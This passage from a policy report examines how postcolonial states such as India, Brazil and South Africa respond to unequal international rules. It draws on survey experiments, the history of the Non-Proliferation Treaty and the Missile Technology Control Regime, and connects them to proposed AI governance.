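The Indian effect on perceived discrimination was strongest among people who said they strongly liked the United States. These admirers seem to have taken American conduct as a guide to what is acceptable, whereas the usual worry about hypocrisy is that resentful audiences will cite the messenger's own violations against it. President Trump's refusal of any global scheme to control AI might therefore weaken AI safety norms most among Indians who like the United States. That is speculative, because Gruffydd-Jones tested news of American conduct, not American advocacy. AI safety is also a newer subject for most Indians than minority rights were in 2019, and the effect may be reversed on unfamiliar subjects. His sample was also more urban and better educated than India as a whole, and it included too few Muslims and members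 of the lowest castes to show how they would respond.

### An invitation from an American student

An American name can also be an advantage. *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* (Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson, 2018) reports a field experiment on government officials in Peru, a former Spanish colony. In July and August 2017, students from Brigham Young University in Utah and a similar number of Peruvian students contacted officials by email and telephone, offering to demonstrate a free Spanish-language website that summarised more than 400 studies of which development policies work. An algorithm randomly assigned students to officials, and each student stated their nationality.

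| Response to 2,251 contacts | American student | Peruvian student |
|---|---|---|
| Official showed interest | 13.9% | 6.4% |
| Official declined | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Meeting took place | 7.2% | 4.3% |

Hawkins and his co-authors expected the difference because they thought officials would associate Americans with good universities and successful policies. Officials may instead have found a foreign visitor more interesting, or thought one might prove a useful contact. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Each side also had only six to eight students, so a few unusually persuasive or clumsy people could account for part of the gap. The team also suspected that one assistant had misreported refusals.

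This is rare evidence about what officials do, rather than what they or their voters say. But the officials gave up at most half an hour, received free knowledge in return, and did not have to forgo anything else, so the result fits an explanation based on interests as well as one based on identity. It does count against the idea that officials in former colonies reject an American approach simply because it is American. The same Peruvian ministry might welcome American help with testing AI models and object to an American limit on buying them.

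Hawkins and colleagues had also planned to include India and Tanzania, but they found few email addresses for Tanzanian officials, and Indian officials almost never replied. Reaching officials by telephone or in person required the local language, which the American researchers did not speak, so the team dropped both countries. The result therefore applies only to Peru in 2017.

### Governments as messengers to their own people

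People usually hear about foreign proposals from their own government, campaigners or the press, rather than directly from the foreigners making them. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2020) compared such sources in an experiment on almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents read praise or criticism of the United Nations, the European Union, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization or the North American Free Trade Agreement. The message came from a national government, civil society organisations or the international body itself.

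In experiments on five international bodies, messages about a body changed people's opinions more when they came from governments or civil society than when they came from the body itself. Criticism had more effect than praise, and it made no difference whether a message was about how a body made decisions or what it achieved. Messages about the United Nations and the European Union had an effect less often than messages about the other three.

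All three countries are rich, and two of them are former colonial powers. If people in Pakistan respond in a similar way, though, a UN agency's support for its own AI rules would sway them little, while their foreign minister's criticism of those rules would sway them a lot. Their opinion of an American proposal would then depend heavily on how their government described it. That makes it harder to explain a government's position by public opinion, because the government partly shapes that opinion.

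Governments also defend themselves when accused, and Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how well these defences work. About 2,800 Americans read about an unnamed country that seemed to have invaded a neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. In some versions the government denied the facts. In others it said the rule was out of date, or accepted the rule but claimed special circumstances, such as a threat from terrorists. Some respondents then also read a rebuttal from a UN expert body.

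Denials reduced respondents' willingness to punish the country by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), and claims of special circumstances reduced it by more. Attacking the rule had no clear effect. The UN rebuttal cancelled out the effect of denials but only part of the effect of claiming special circumstances. Telling respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias did not reliably weaken its rebuttals. In an earlier version, rebuttals from UN experts and from the Security Council did not differ consistently in their effect. Among Americans, then, the content of the UN's rebuttals mattered more than the UN's reputation or which UN body issued them.

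Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials recruited through LinkedIn from foreign and defence ministries. When the accused government pleaded special circumstances, Northern officials, mostly Americans, became much less willing to punish it, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Officials from the global South, including Indians, Pakistanis and Nigerians, hardly responded to that plea but did respond to denials.

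This might mean that Southern officials care more about whether the accused did what it is accused of than about its excuses. In the Southern group, certainty about the facts predicted support for punishment but outrage did not, while in the North both did. But the evidence is thin. Only 2% of the people Morse and Pratt contacted took part, and more than half of those were Americans, which leaves fewer than 125 Southern officials across seven versions of the text. Differences between North and South as large as these would arise by chance 14 to 19% of the time. Diplomats trying to persuade officials in New Delhi or Abuja that AI is dangerous would still do well to bring test results.

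### What people want from AI rules

There is better evidence on which AI rules people in postcolonial states want than on whom they want to hear from. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between packages whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately, which observers of real diplomacy can't do.

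Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, would be developed by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents made nine choices between such proposals, covering AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Overall, they chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

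People in Brazil, India and South Africa all preferred international regulation to national regulation, as Germans and Britons did. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to each country's position in the industry, since people in the two leading AI powers have less to gain from shared rules. This explanation, based on interests, fits Brazil and South Africa well but India less well, because the index the study uses places India, like Germany and Britain, among the ten leading countries in AI.

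However, support for regulation varied among the three postcolonial publics. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, Indians averaged 4.8 and South Africans 5.1, the two lowest scores among the seven countries, though both are above the midpoint of 4. Brazilians averaged 5.3, about the same as Germans. Indian and Chinese respondents had the weakest preference for safety over innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and governments. UN speeches about a handful of companies deciding for the world may not reflect the worries of voters in these countries, although respondents may have been thinking of local firms.

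The Indian figures need particular caution. More than half of the Indian respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. People with little education made up only 5% of the Indian sample, so the pollster gave their answers up to 17 times the weight of an average respondent's. The main results held both when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the weights and when they kept only attentive respondents.

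The proposals in this experiment did not identify a messenger. Respondents learned that "government authorities" would write a rule and that it would apply internationally, but not whose authorities these were or who had called for the rule. An Indian who chose the international option might have imagined a UN treaty, or a club that India had helped to found. The preference is evidence that Indians don't object to international AI rules as such, but it doesn't show how they would respond to one from Washington.

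A version much closer to the question would also name the proposer, for example the United States, China, Kenya, the UN or an AI company, and say whether countries that accepted the rule kept access to the most capable models. If the American label reduced support by as much with guaranteed access as without it, that would suggest respondents were reacting to the messenger. If the guarantee removed most of the American disadvantage, respondents were mainly using the label to infer the terms.

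For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) polled 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about military uses of AI and their views of great powers. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States tended to support military AI more, and in Europe, so did people who distrusted Russia. Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor of support, followed by a hawkish outlook. These are correlations, and the survey covered no country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

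However, Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, which should worry anyone who campaigns on the dangers of AI. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that some respondents regard a dangerous technology as one their country can't do without. An audience that already suspects it is being excluded might likewise conclude from a sincere warning that, if the models are that powerful, Pakistan needs its own.

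### From publics to governments

The public's responses can be a fair guide to how officials reason. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, the officials as a group responded to denials, excuses and rebuttals much as the American public did. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional jobs had the same preferences as everyone else, except that they put somewhat less weight on safety and more on government control. So the experiments may well reveal habits of judgement that ministers share, such as discounting what an interested party says.

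Survey experiments are a much worse guide to what governments will do than to public opinion. The four countries in Chaudoin and Lim's survey show this, because their governments had already had to take positions on Russia when the UN General Assembly voted in 2022 on resolutions condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

| Country | Public trust in the United States, 2024 (out of 100) | Government's position on the 2022 resolutions |
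|---|---|---|
| India | 67.7 | Abstained |
| South Africa | 52.5 | Abstained |
| Indonesia | 43.9 | In favour |
| Turkey | 36.3 | In favour |

The governments whose publics trusted the United States least voted for the position Washington favoured, and the two whose publics trusted it most abstained. The two years between the votes and the survey may explain some of this, and online samples do not represent India's population well. Even so, if public distrust of the messenger determined policy, the table should show roughly the opposite pattern.

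Support for particular measures matched policy no better. South Africans were the most favourable to sanctions on Russia, averaging 3.2 on a five-point scale, and Indonesians the least, averaging 2.8. Neither government joined the sanctions. South Africa and India have long-standing ties with Russia, which would have given their governments reason to abstain whichever country had made the accusation.

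Public opinion probably influences speeches more than enforcement. A two-point fall in belief could still matter to a minister looking for a popular line to take against Washington. It is much less likely to decide whether customs officers in Lagos search a container for chips. Few Nigerians have been polled on that question, and most have no reason to hold a view.

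## Unequal duties and the dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments reveal more through what they ratify and open to inspectors than their citizens do in opinion polls. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, has produced more than half a century of such evidence. It has 191 members, and the dispute over it made "nuclear apartheid" a familiar phrase. Very different states have championed nuclear restraint on different terms, so the record allows some comparisons that AI diplomacy does not yet allow.

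### Who promised what

The dispute goes back to how the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, limits the term to states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The date had already passed when the drafters finished, so no country could rush a test to qualify. India first exploded a device in 1974. To join today, it would have to dismantle its arsenal and enter as a state without nuclear weapons.

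| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other member |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep theirs, but may not transfer them or help others to build them | May not make or acquire them, or seek help to make them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it on all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | A right to it, and a duty to help others | The same right, with special consideration for developing areas |
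| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
| Changing the treaty (Article VIII) | Each has a veto | A veto only while on the governing board of the inspecting agency |

In return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the non-nuclear members got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. They also got the same commitment from their neighbours to give up nuclear weapons, which probably mattered more to many of them.

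The promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith is much harder to check than the promise not to build nuclear weapons, which inspectors can test by looking for undeclared plutonium. Article VI sets no deadline and names no body to judge whether the talks are serious, so a nuclear state that has broken its promise looks much like one that is merely slow.

Members could extend the treaty after 25 years by a simple majority, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Amending it is far harder, because it takes a majority of all members, including all five nuclear states and every member on the IAEA's board. India therefore has no realistic hope that the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states will move.

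The bargain depended on distinguishing civilian nuclear power from weapons programmes. The distinction is blurred even for nuclear technology, since a member may enrich uranium for fuel and come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist, points out in the magazine Asterisk that it is less useful for AI, because safety experts worry about civilian systems as much as military ones. A country could give up the bomb and keep its reactors, but if it gave up frontier AI it would also lose most of the peaceful benefits, unless somebody guaranteed it access to other people's models.

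### India's case and the replies

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks in the 1960s, argued that existing arsenals were most of the proliferation problem, so a treaty that stopped only new ones would leave most of it unaddressed. India and seven other non-aligned states, among them Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil, pressed for a balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the General Assembly endorsed that principle in 1965. By 1967 Trivedi was using the word "apartheid". His main complaint then was that the draft treaty would stop India from setting off nuclear explosions even for peaceful engineering work.

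The best-known version came three decades later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), which defended the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. Jaswant Singh advised the Indian prime minister on defence and foreign affairs, so he was as interested a party as any AI executive at the Security Council.

He argues that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate, so India could not accept a rule that arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots. Few governments would deny that these interests are equal, but unequal rules may still be the best way to serve them. If every new arsenal makes nuclear war more likely, a Sri Lankan is safer with five nuclear states than with twenty-five, and has a reason to accept a treaty she thinks unfair. Robichaud recalls that President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear capability by the 1970s.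 Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

Singh then argues that Western governments insist on keeping nuclear weapons because they think deterrence works, so "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" Governments in Washington and Paris have no good answer, but this shows only that they are inconsistent, and they may be wrong about deterrence rather than about India. A critic in the regional magazine Himal Southasian made a similar argument in response to the tests. India's own doctrine had been that nuclear deterrence is "abhorrent", and on that view other countries' reliance on it is no reason to copy them.

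The next premise is that the inequality had become permanent. Singh argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 made nuclear weapons legitimate for ever in five countries' hands, and ended a period in which India could live with a nuclear option it did not exercise. The legal reply is that the Article VI duty survived the extension. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the disarmament talks must reach a conclusion, and in 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals (InDepthNews, 2026). Later events have supported Singh's view more than the legal reply. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and more than 12,000 warheads remain, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service.

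Singh also argues that India was unusually exposed. He writes that four nuclear powers protected NATO and its partners from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and that the United States protected the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which left out only Africa and southern Asia. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Singh accuses China of helping Pakistan to build one in flagrant violation of the treaty. The critic in Himal Southasian answered that relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved and that the threat was smaller in 1998 than ten years earlier. Pakistan tested its own weapons a fortnight after India did. Singh calls this predictable, which makes India's tests hard to defend as a gain in security, although he replies that Pakistan already had the bomb and had merely been hiding it.

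His last premise is that restraint had earned India nothing. India had proposed a test ban in 1954, a fair non-proliferation treaty in 1965 and a phased plan for abolition in 1988, and had gone nearly 25 years without a second test. The nuclear powers turned down most of the proposals. India did better after it gave up restraint. In 2008 the supplier countries exempted it from their nuclear trade rules.

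Singh concluded that India should have either universal disarmament or equal security. Trivedi had used much the same premises to ask for a better treaty, but Singh used them to justify a weapon. The difference seems to come from the premise about India's exposure, which concerns its geography and would hold even if the treaty were perfectly fair.

Singh makes an admission that bears on that premise. He writes that India first told other governments that the nuclear question was a matter of its national security only in 1996, during the test-ban talks. Yet he also describes Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri looking into an underground explosion in the mid-1960s because of concerns about China, and Indira Gandhi seeking international guarantees without success. India had been arguing about equality in public while privately seeking protection, partly from the powers it accused of discrimination,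 including the United States, so it did not consider their promises worthless.

None of this means the grievance is insincere. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders about security and a widespread public desire for international recognition. That desire makes it hard to separate fairness from interest, because the treaty denies India equal rank and India would benefit from having it.

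The treaty does not divide states by race or colonial history, although the word apartheid also suggests that it does. China is among the privileged states, while West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Canada have exactly the same duties as Ghana. Some of them resented this too. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's former chancellor, likened the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, the wartime American scheme for stripping Germany of its heavy industry. Germans invoked their own national humiliation, as Indians did theirs. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, both under American protection that India did not have.

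### The former colonies that signed

India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined the treaty. Bangladesh and Sri Lanka were once under British rule, like India, but are parties to it. Every African state is also a party except South Sudan, the continent's youngest.

This is the obvious reply to the charge of nuclear apartheid, but it is weaker than it looks. Bangladesh gave up almost nothing by joining in 1979, because it had no weapons programme. States with more capacity to build weapons took longer to join or stayed out. Robichaud thinks most countries gave up the bomb after weighing the advantages and disadvantages, including alliances, export controls, sanctions and the threat of force. A government can sign under those conditions and still consider the treaty unjust, and many members have called it unjust for decades.

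A better reply is that the treaty protects its members from one another. Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe all stayed out until 1991, the year South Africa joined. South Africa had said it would sign if the region's other states did. Zimbabwe's government had good reason to distrust the British and American governments, which were depositaries of the treaty, but it had a stronger interest in whether South Africa had nuclear weapons. Pakistan has made the same kind of calculation and stayed out. For years it offered to join if India did, a condition that depended on its neighbour and not on who was asking.

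Africa also shows the limits of exclusion as an explanation for India's refusal to join the treaty. By Singh's account, Africans were as far outside the nuclear umbrellas as Indians. African states had been colonies more recently than India, and for part of the 1980s several of them shared a region with a hostile, nuclear-armed South Africa, yet most of them joined. Unlike them, India had the ability to build a bomb and a long border with China.

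### The same restraint from other champions

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, but Ireland started the campaign for it. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed the idea to the General Assembly in 1958 and kept raising it until 1961, when the Assembly adopted his resolution unanimously. He wanted the nuclear states to promise not to hand over their weapons or the knowledge needed to build them, and all other states to promise not to make or acquire them. A small, neutral former colony was asking most of the world to renounce weapons that a few states would keep, and India agreed.

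India accepted an unequal rule from Ireland and refused one from the superpowers, but it is hard to attribute the difference to the messenger because almost everything else had changed too. Aiken's resolution was not binding, set no cut-off date and sent no inspectors. When India accepted it, China had not yet attacked across the Himalayas or tested a bomb. By 1967 the authorship had also changed, with the two superpowers tabling identical drafts that they had worked out between themselves. The United States changed its position on Aiken's resolutions even though the messenger was the same. It abstained on his 1960 text because it was worried about its nuclear arrangements with NATO allies, not because it distrusted Ireland, and it supported the 1961 text.

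Latin American states went further and wrote a binding ban. After the Cuban missile crisis, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of the region, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the talks. The resulting Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT. Every member gives up nuclear weapons on the same terms, and a protocol commits nuclear powers that ratify it not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have signed the treaty, Cuba last, in 1995. France and China, which were then refusing to join the NPT, had both ratified the protocol by 1974, although it required little of either of them.

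African governments began for a different reason. France had started testing nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, and in 1964 the Organisation of African Unity called for the continent to be free of them. The treaty, named after South Africa's nuclear research site at Pelindaba, opened for signature only in 1996, once South Africa had disarmed.

Latin American and African governments wanted a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and drafted one themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that former colonies saw the norm as a Western trick. But a regional messenger and equal terms did not persuade the states with the most to give up. Argentina did not ratify Tlatelolco until 1994. Brazil ratified in 1968 but attached conditions that kept the treaty from applying to it until 1994, by which time both countries had abandoned their secret nuclear work. In South Asia, Pakistan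 proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1974, soon after India's first test, and India opposed it, partly because it would leave out China. Pakistan was a former British colony proposing equal duties, but it was also India's chief rival, so India's refusal cannot show how it would have responded to a friendly state.

Robichaud sees these zones as valuable because a state that joined one and ratified the NPT could credibly show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb, and so avoid an arms race that neither side wanted. This is a fairly pure costly signal, since inspectors would probably catch a state that cheated eventually.

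### South Africa in 1995

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled six bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and publicly disclosed the bombs in 1993. Nelson Mandela's government represented South Africa in New York in 1995, when the treaty's members met to decide how long it should last.

The United States and its allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia and others in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly postcolonial states that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, preferred extending it for fixed periods, which would preserve their leverage over the nuclear powers. South Africa supported indefinite extension but proposed combining it with stronger reviews every five years and a set of agreed principles on disarmament. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka presided, and members adopted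 the package without a vote.

South Africa had an exceptionally strong claim to be heard. It had given up its own nuclear weapons before asking other states to keep forgoing them, and its new leaders had defeated apartheid, the system to which critics compared the treaty. Some of its influence, though, came from the better terms offered to undecided states, which got stronger treaty reviews and a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation. Arab states also received a separate resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. American diplomats had been lobbying capitals for months, and more than a hundred states had already signed on to indefinite extension, enough to pass it on a vote. South Africa probably helped turn a divisive majority into a consensus, but probably did not determine whether the treaty survived.

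South Africa's disarmament was also less clear as a costly signal than it looks. De Klerk's government gave up the weapons, but Mandela's got the credit. Some historians suspect that the outgoing white government did not want to leave the bomb to its successors, and if so, de Klerk sacrificed less than it appeared. This ambiguity doesn't seem to have bothered other states. Mandela's government also sent a signal by choosing not to rebuild the programme when it could have tried.

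India had no vote in 1995, and South Africa's support for extending the treaty did not soften India's view. Singh calls the extension a fatal setback to disarmament and lists it among India's reasons for testing. Three years after Mandela's government endorsed the treaty, he described the system as "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

### A ban with equal terms

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, seemed to be what India's argument called for. It forbids every member to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, with no cutoff date and no privileged class of states. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort to start negotiations, and 122 states voted for the text. By mid-2019, 24 states had ratified it, according to *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons signature and ratification updates*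 (2019), published by the British disarmament campaign CND. Of these, only Austria, the Holy See, New Zealand and San Marino belonged to the rich Western world.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons now has 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica. No nuclear-armed state is among them. India and Pakistan both abstained on the resolution that opened the talks and did not take part in them.

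India's refusal to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons appears to seriously weaken the claim that it objected to the messenger or to discriminatory terms. The treaty's terms were equal, and its leading champions were mostly India's own partners from the South. India's defenders have a decent answer. India asked for universal disarmament, but none of the other nuclear states will join the treaty, so India would be disarming alone next to China and Pakistan. That answer is consistent with everything Singh wrote, but it also implies that fair terms were never going to be enough and that what China and Pakistan did mattered more.

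Support for the ban treaty is broad among states without nuclear weapons, but ratification has been slow. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 33 of 45 Asian states as members, signatories or other supporters. It also finds that after about three and a half years the treaty was gaining members more slowly than the other major treaties on weapons of mass destruction had at the same age. Brazil was the first country to sign, in 2017, but in 2024 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) still listed it among the signatories that had not ratified.

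South Africa's ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, presided over the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, which ended on 4 December 2026. Members agreed by consensus on a declaration and nine decisions, including a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a decision on a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach because no member has nuclear weapons. The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

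### France, China and Brazil come in

Unequal duties do not explain why France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992, since it would have given both states the privileges of nuclear powers even though neither had joined the original bargain. France refused to sign in 1968 but promised to behave as though it were a member. China denounced the treaty, in terms similar to India's, as a superpower device for keeping a nuclear monopoly, even though the treaty would have recognised China's own weapons.

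The treaty that France and China joined in 1992 had the same text as in 1968. But the Cold War had ended, inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme the year before, and South Africa had just joined. Both governments were now more worried about who might get the bomb next than about superpower control. China dropped its charge of monopoly once its interests had changed, which suggests that governments can abandon such charges when they no longer need them. Even so, China may have sincerely believed in 1968 that the superpowers were conspiring against it, since its relations with both were very poor.

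Other non-colonial states have made the charge too. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US offer to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance, and argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Hatz also notes that clubs of advanced states built on controlling AI chips risk dividing the world into ranks, a criticism made earlier of the nuclear regime.

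Brazil's long route to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence in the nuclear record that terms matter in themselves. Its diplomats complained in the late 1960s and 1970s that the treaty froze the distribution of world power. Under military rule, Brazil ran a secret nuclear programme alongside its civilian one. After civilians took over in 1985, long-standing rivals Brazil and Argentina began visiting each other's nuclear sites. Brazil's 1988 constitution allowed only peaceful nuclear activity. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other, then signed an agreement that let the IAEA inspect both.

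By 1994, Brazil had accepted almost everything the NPT would require, including international inspectors, while still refusing to join. It took on the burdens of compliance without signing, the reverse of what a government does when it signs only for show. Brazil accepted the norm from Argentina on reciprocal terms but rejected it in a treaty that exempted five countries. Argentina was a rival, so a friendlier messenger does not explain the difference.

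Brazil nonetheless joined in 1998, although the treaty was as unequal as before. It had already accepted the inspections, so it had little to lose by signing, and staying out with India, Pakistan and Israel had become an embarrassment. Its Congress attached an understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps towards eliminating their weapons. The objection to unequal terms seems to have been strong enough to delay Brazil's signature for about seven years after it had accepted the treaty's substance, but not to prevent it.

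The same objection arose over the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules that the IAEA drew up in the 1990s after it had missed Iraq's weapons programme. States accept it voluntarily, and Robichaud counts 140 that have. Brazil has refused. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any extension of the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. This is a consistent objection to the treaty's terms, but Brazil also has interests to protect. In 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much inspectors could see of its uranium centrifuges, whose design it regards as a commercial secret, and its navy wants a nuclear-powered submarine. South Africa, which makes the same complaints about disarmament, has had the Protocol in force since 2002. Since both countries share the grievance, something else must explain Brazil's refusal, and the likeliest explanations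 are its centrifuges and submarine plans.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The latest five-yearly review of the NPT ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia did so over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the issue was Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats said the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

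The conference presidency of Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador, tested whether a fair broker can overcome a dispute over terms. Vietnam is a former French colony that fought the United States and now trades with it. Viet circulated drafts early and cut the text from 13 pages to eight. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he told delegates, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that all members felt the process had been transparent and inclusive. The conference still failed to reach consensus because no wording could satisfy both the United States and Iran.

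Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. According to the United Nations record, the passages removed or weakened between the first and last drafts covered the urgency of disarmament, criticism of arsenal modernisation, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. That last principle was the standard reply to Singh's complaint about 1995, but the states that benefited from it would not put it in writing.

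Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of manifestly violating their duty to disarm. Iran made this fairness argument while the IAEA's board was finding it in breach of its own inspection duties, so the argument served Iran's interests whether or not it was sincere. The attacks on Iran are harder for other governments to dismiss, because a state that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons and another that never joined bombed a member whose facilities were under inspection. A government in Brasília or Cairo that is weighing stricter inspections may well ask what Iran gained from accepting them, though it would also notice that Iran had been limiting the inspectors' access.

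The postcolonial members mostly stood by the treaty after the failure. Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* reported that the Non-Aligned Movement and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations were among the groups that regretted the outcome and reaffirmed the NPT. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said that non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and that it had expected more from the nuclear ones. This coalition has made that complaint since 1998, and none of the six has left the treaty.

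## Supplier clubs and the Missile Technology Control Regime

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not bound by it, but the countries that made nuclear equipment could still refuse to sell it to India. In 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, seven of them, including the Soviet Union, formed a club in London to agree on what they would withhold. It became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (Sood 2018) recounts the history of this club and three later ones. It was written by Rakesh Sood, who led the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry for eight years. Of the later clubs, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets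 and drones.

### How a supplier club works

A supplier club is a group of technology-holding states that agree among themselves what to sell and to whom. The MTCR is not a treaty and does not legally bind its 35 members. They decide by consensus and have no secretariat or inspectors. They agree on a list of goods and on guidelines for exporting them, and each government then applies the list through its own licences. If an Italian company wants to ship a guidance set to Egypt, an official in Rome decides. If Italy refuses and notifies the other members, they have promised to consult it before selling the same item, so that one member does not profit from another's refusal.

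Egypt has no say at any stage in the MTCR's decisions, though as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty it can complain at that treaty's review conferences and help to block a text. It can adopt the MTCR's guidelines on its own, as the members encourage every country to do, but that would not give it a vote on the list of controlled items.

The regime began in November 1982, when President Ronald Reagan ordered efforts to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles. American officials negotiated in secret for more than four years with the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany), and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

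Speier, one of the American negotiators, explains in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* why they did not want a treaty. He argues that treaty talks drag on while exporters hurry to complete their sales, and that whatever a treaty does not forbid becomes permitted. His main objection is that countries without missiles would demand "peaceful" rocket technology in exchange for signing, which would let them build missiles. He calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with nuclear energy a Faustian bargain of the same kind.

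Speier fairly presents the opposing view that governments support rules they helped to write, so a treaty negotiated by everyone would have more legitimacy. He replies that it would also be weaker. In other words, he would deny buyers a vote because of how they would use it. An Indian diplomat could quote that as proof of technology denial, but the argument doesn't depend on wanting to keep India poor. Anyone who believed that rockets were dangerous, and that most buyers wanted them anyway, would reach the same conclusion.

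### Why a satellite launcher counts as a missile

The regime's strictest controls apply to Category I, which covers complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. It also covers their main parts, such as stages, engines and guidance sets. Members have a strong presumption against exporting these, whatever the buyer's purpose, and they never export the factories that make them. Category II covers lesser components and materials, which each government judges case by case.

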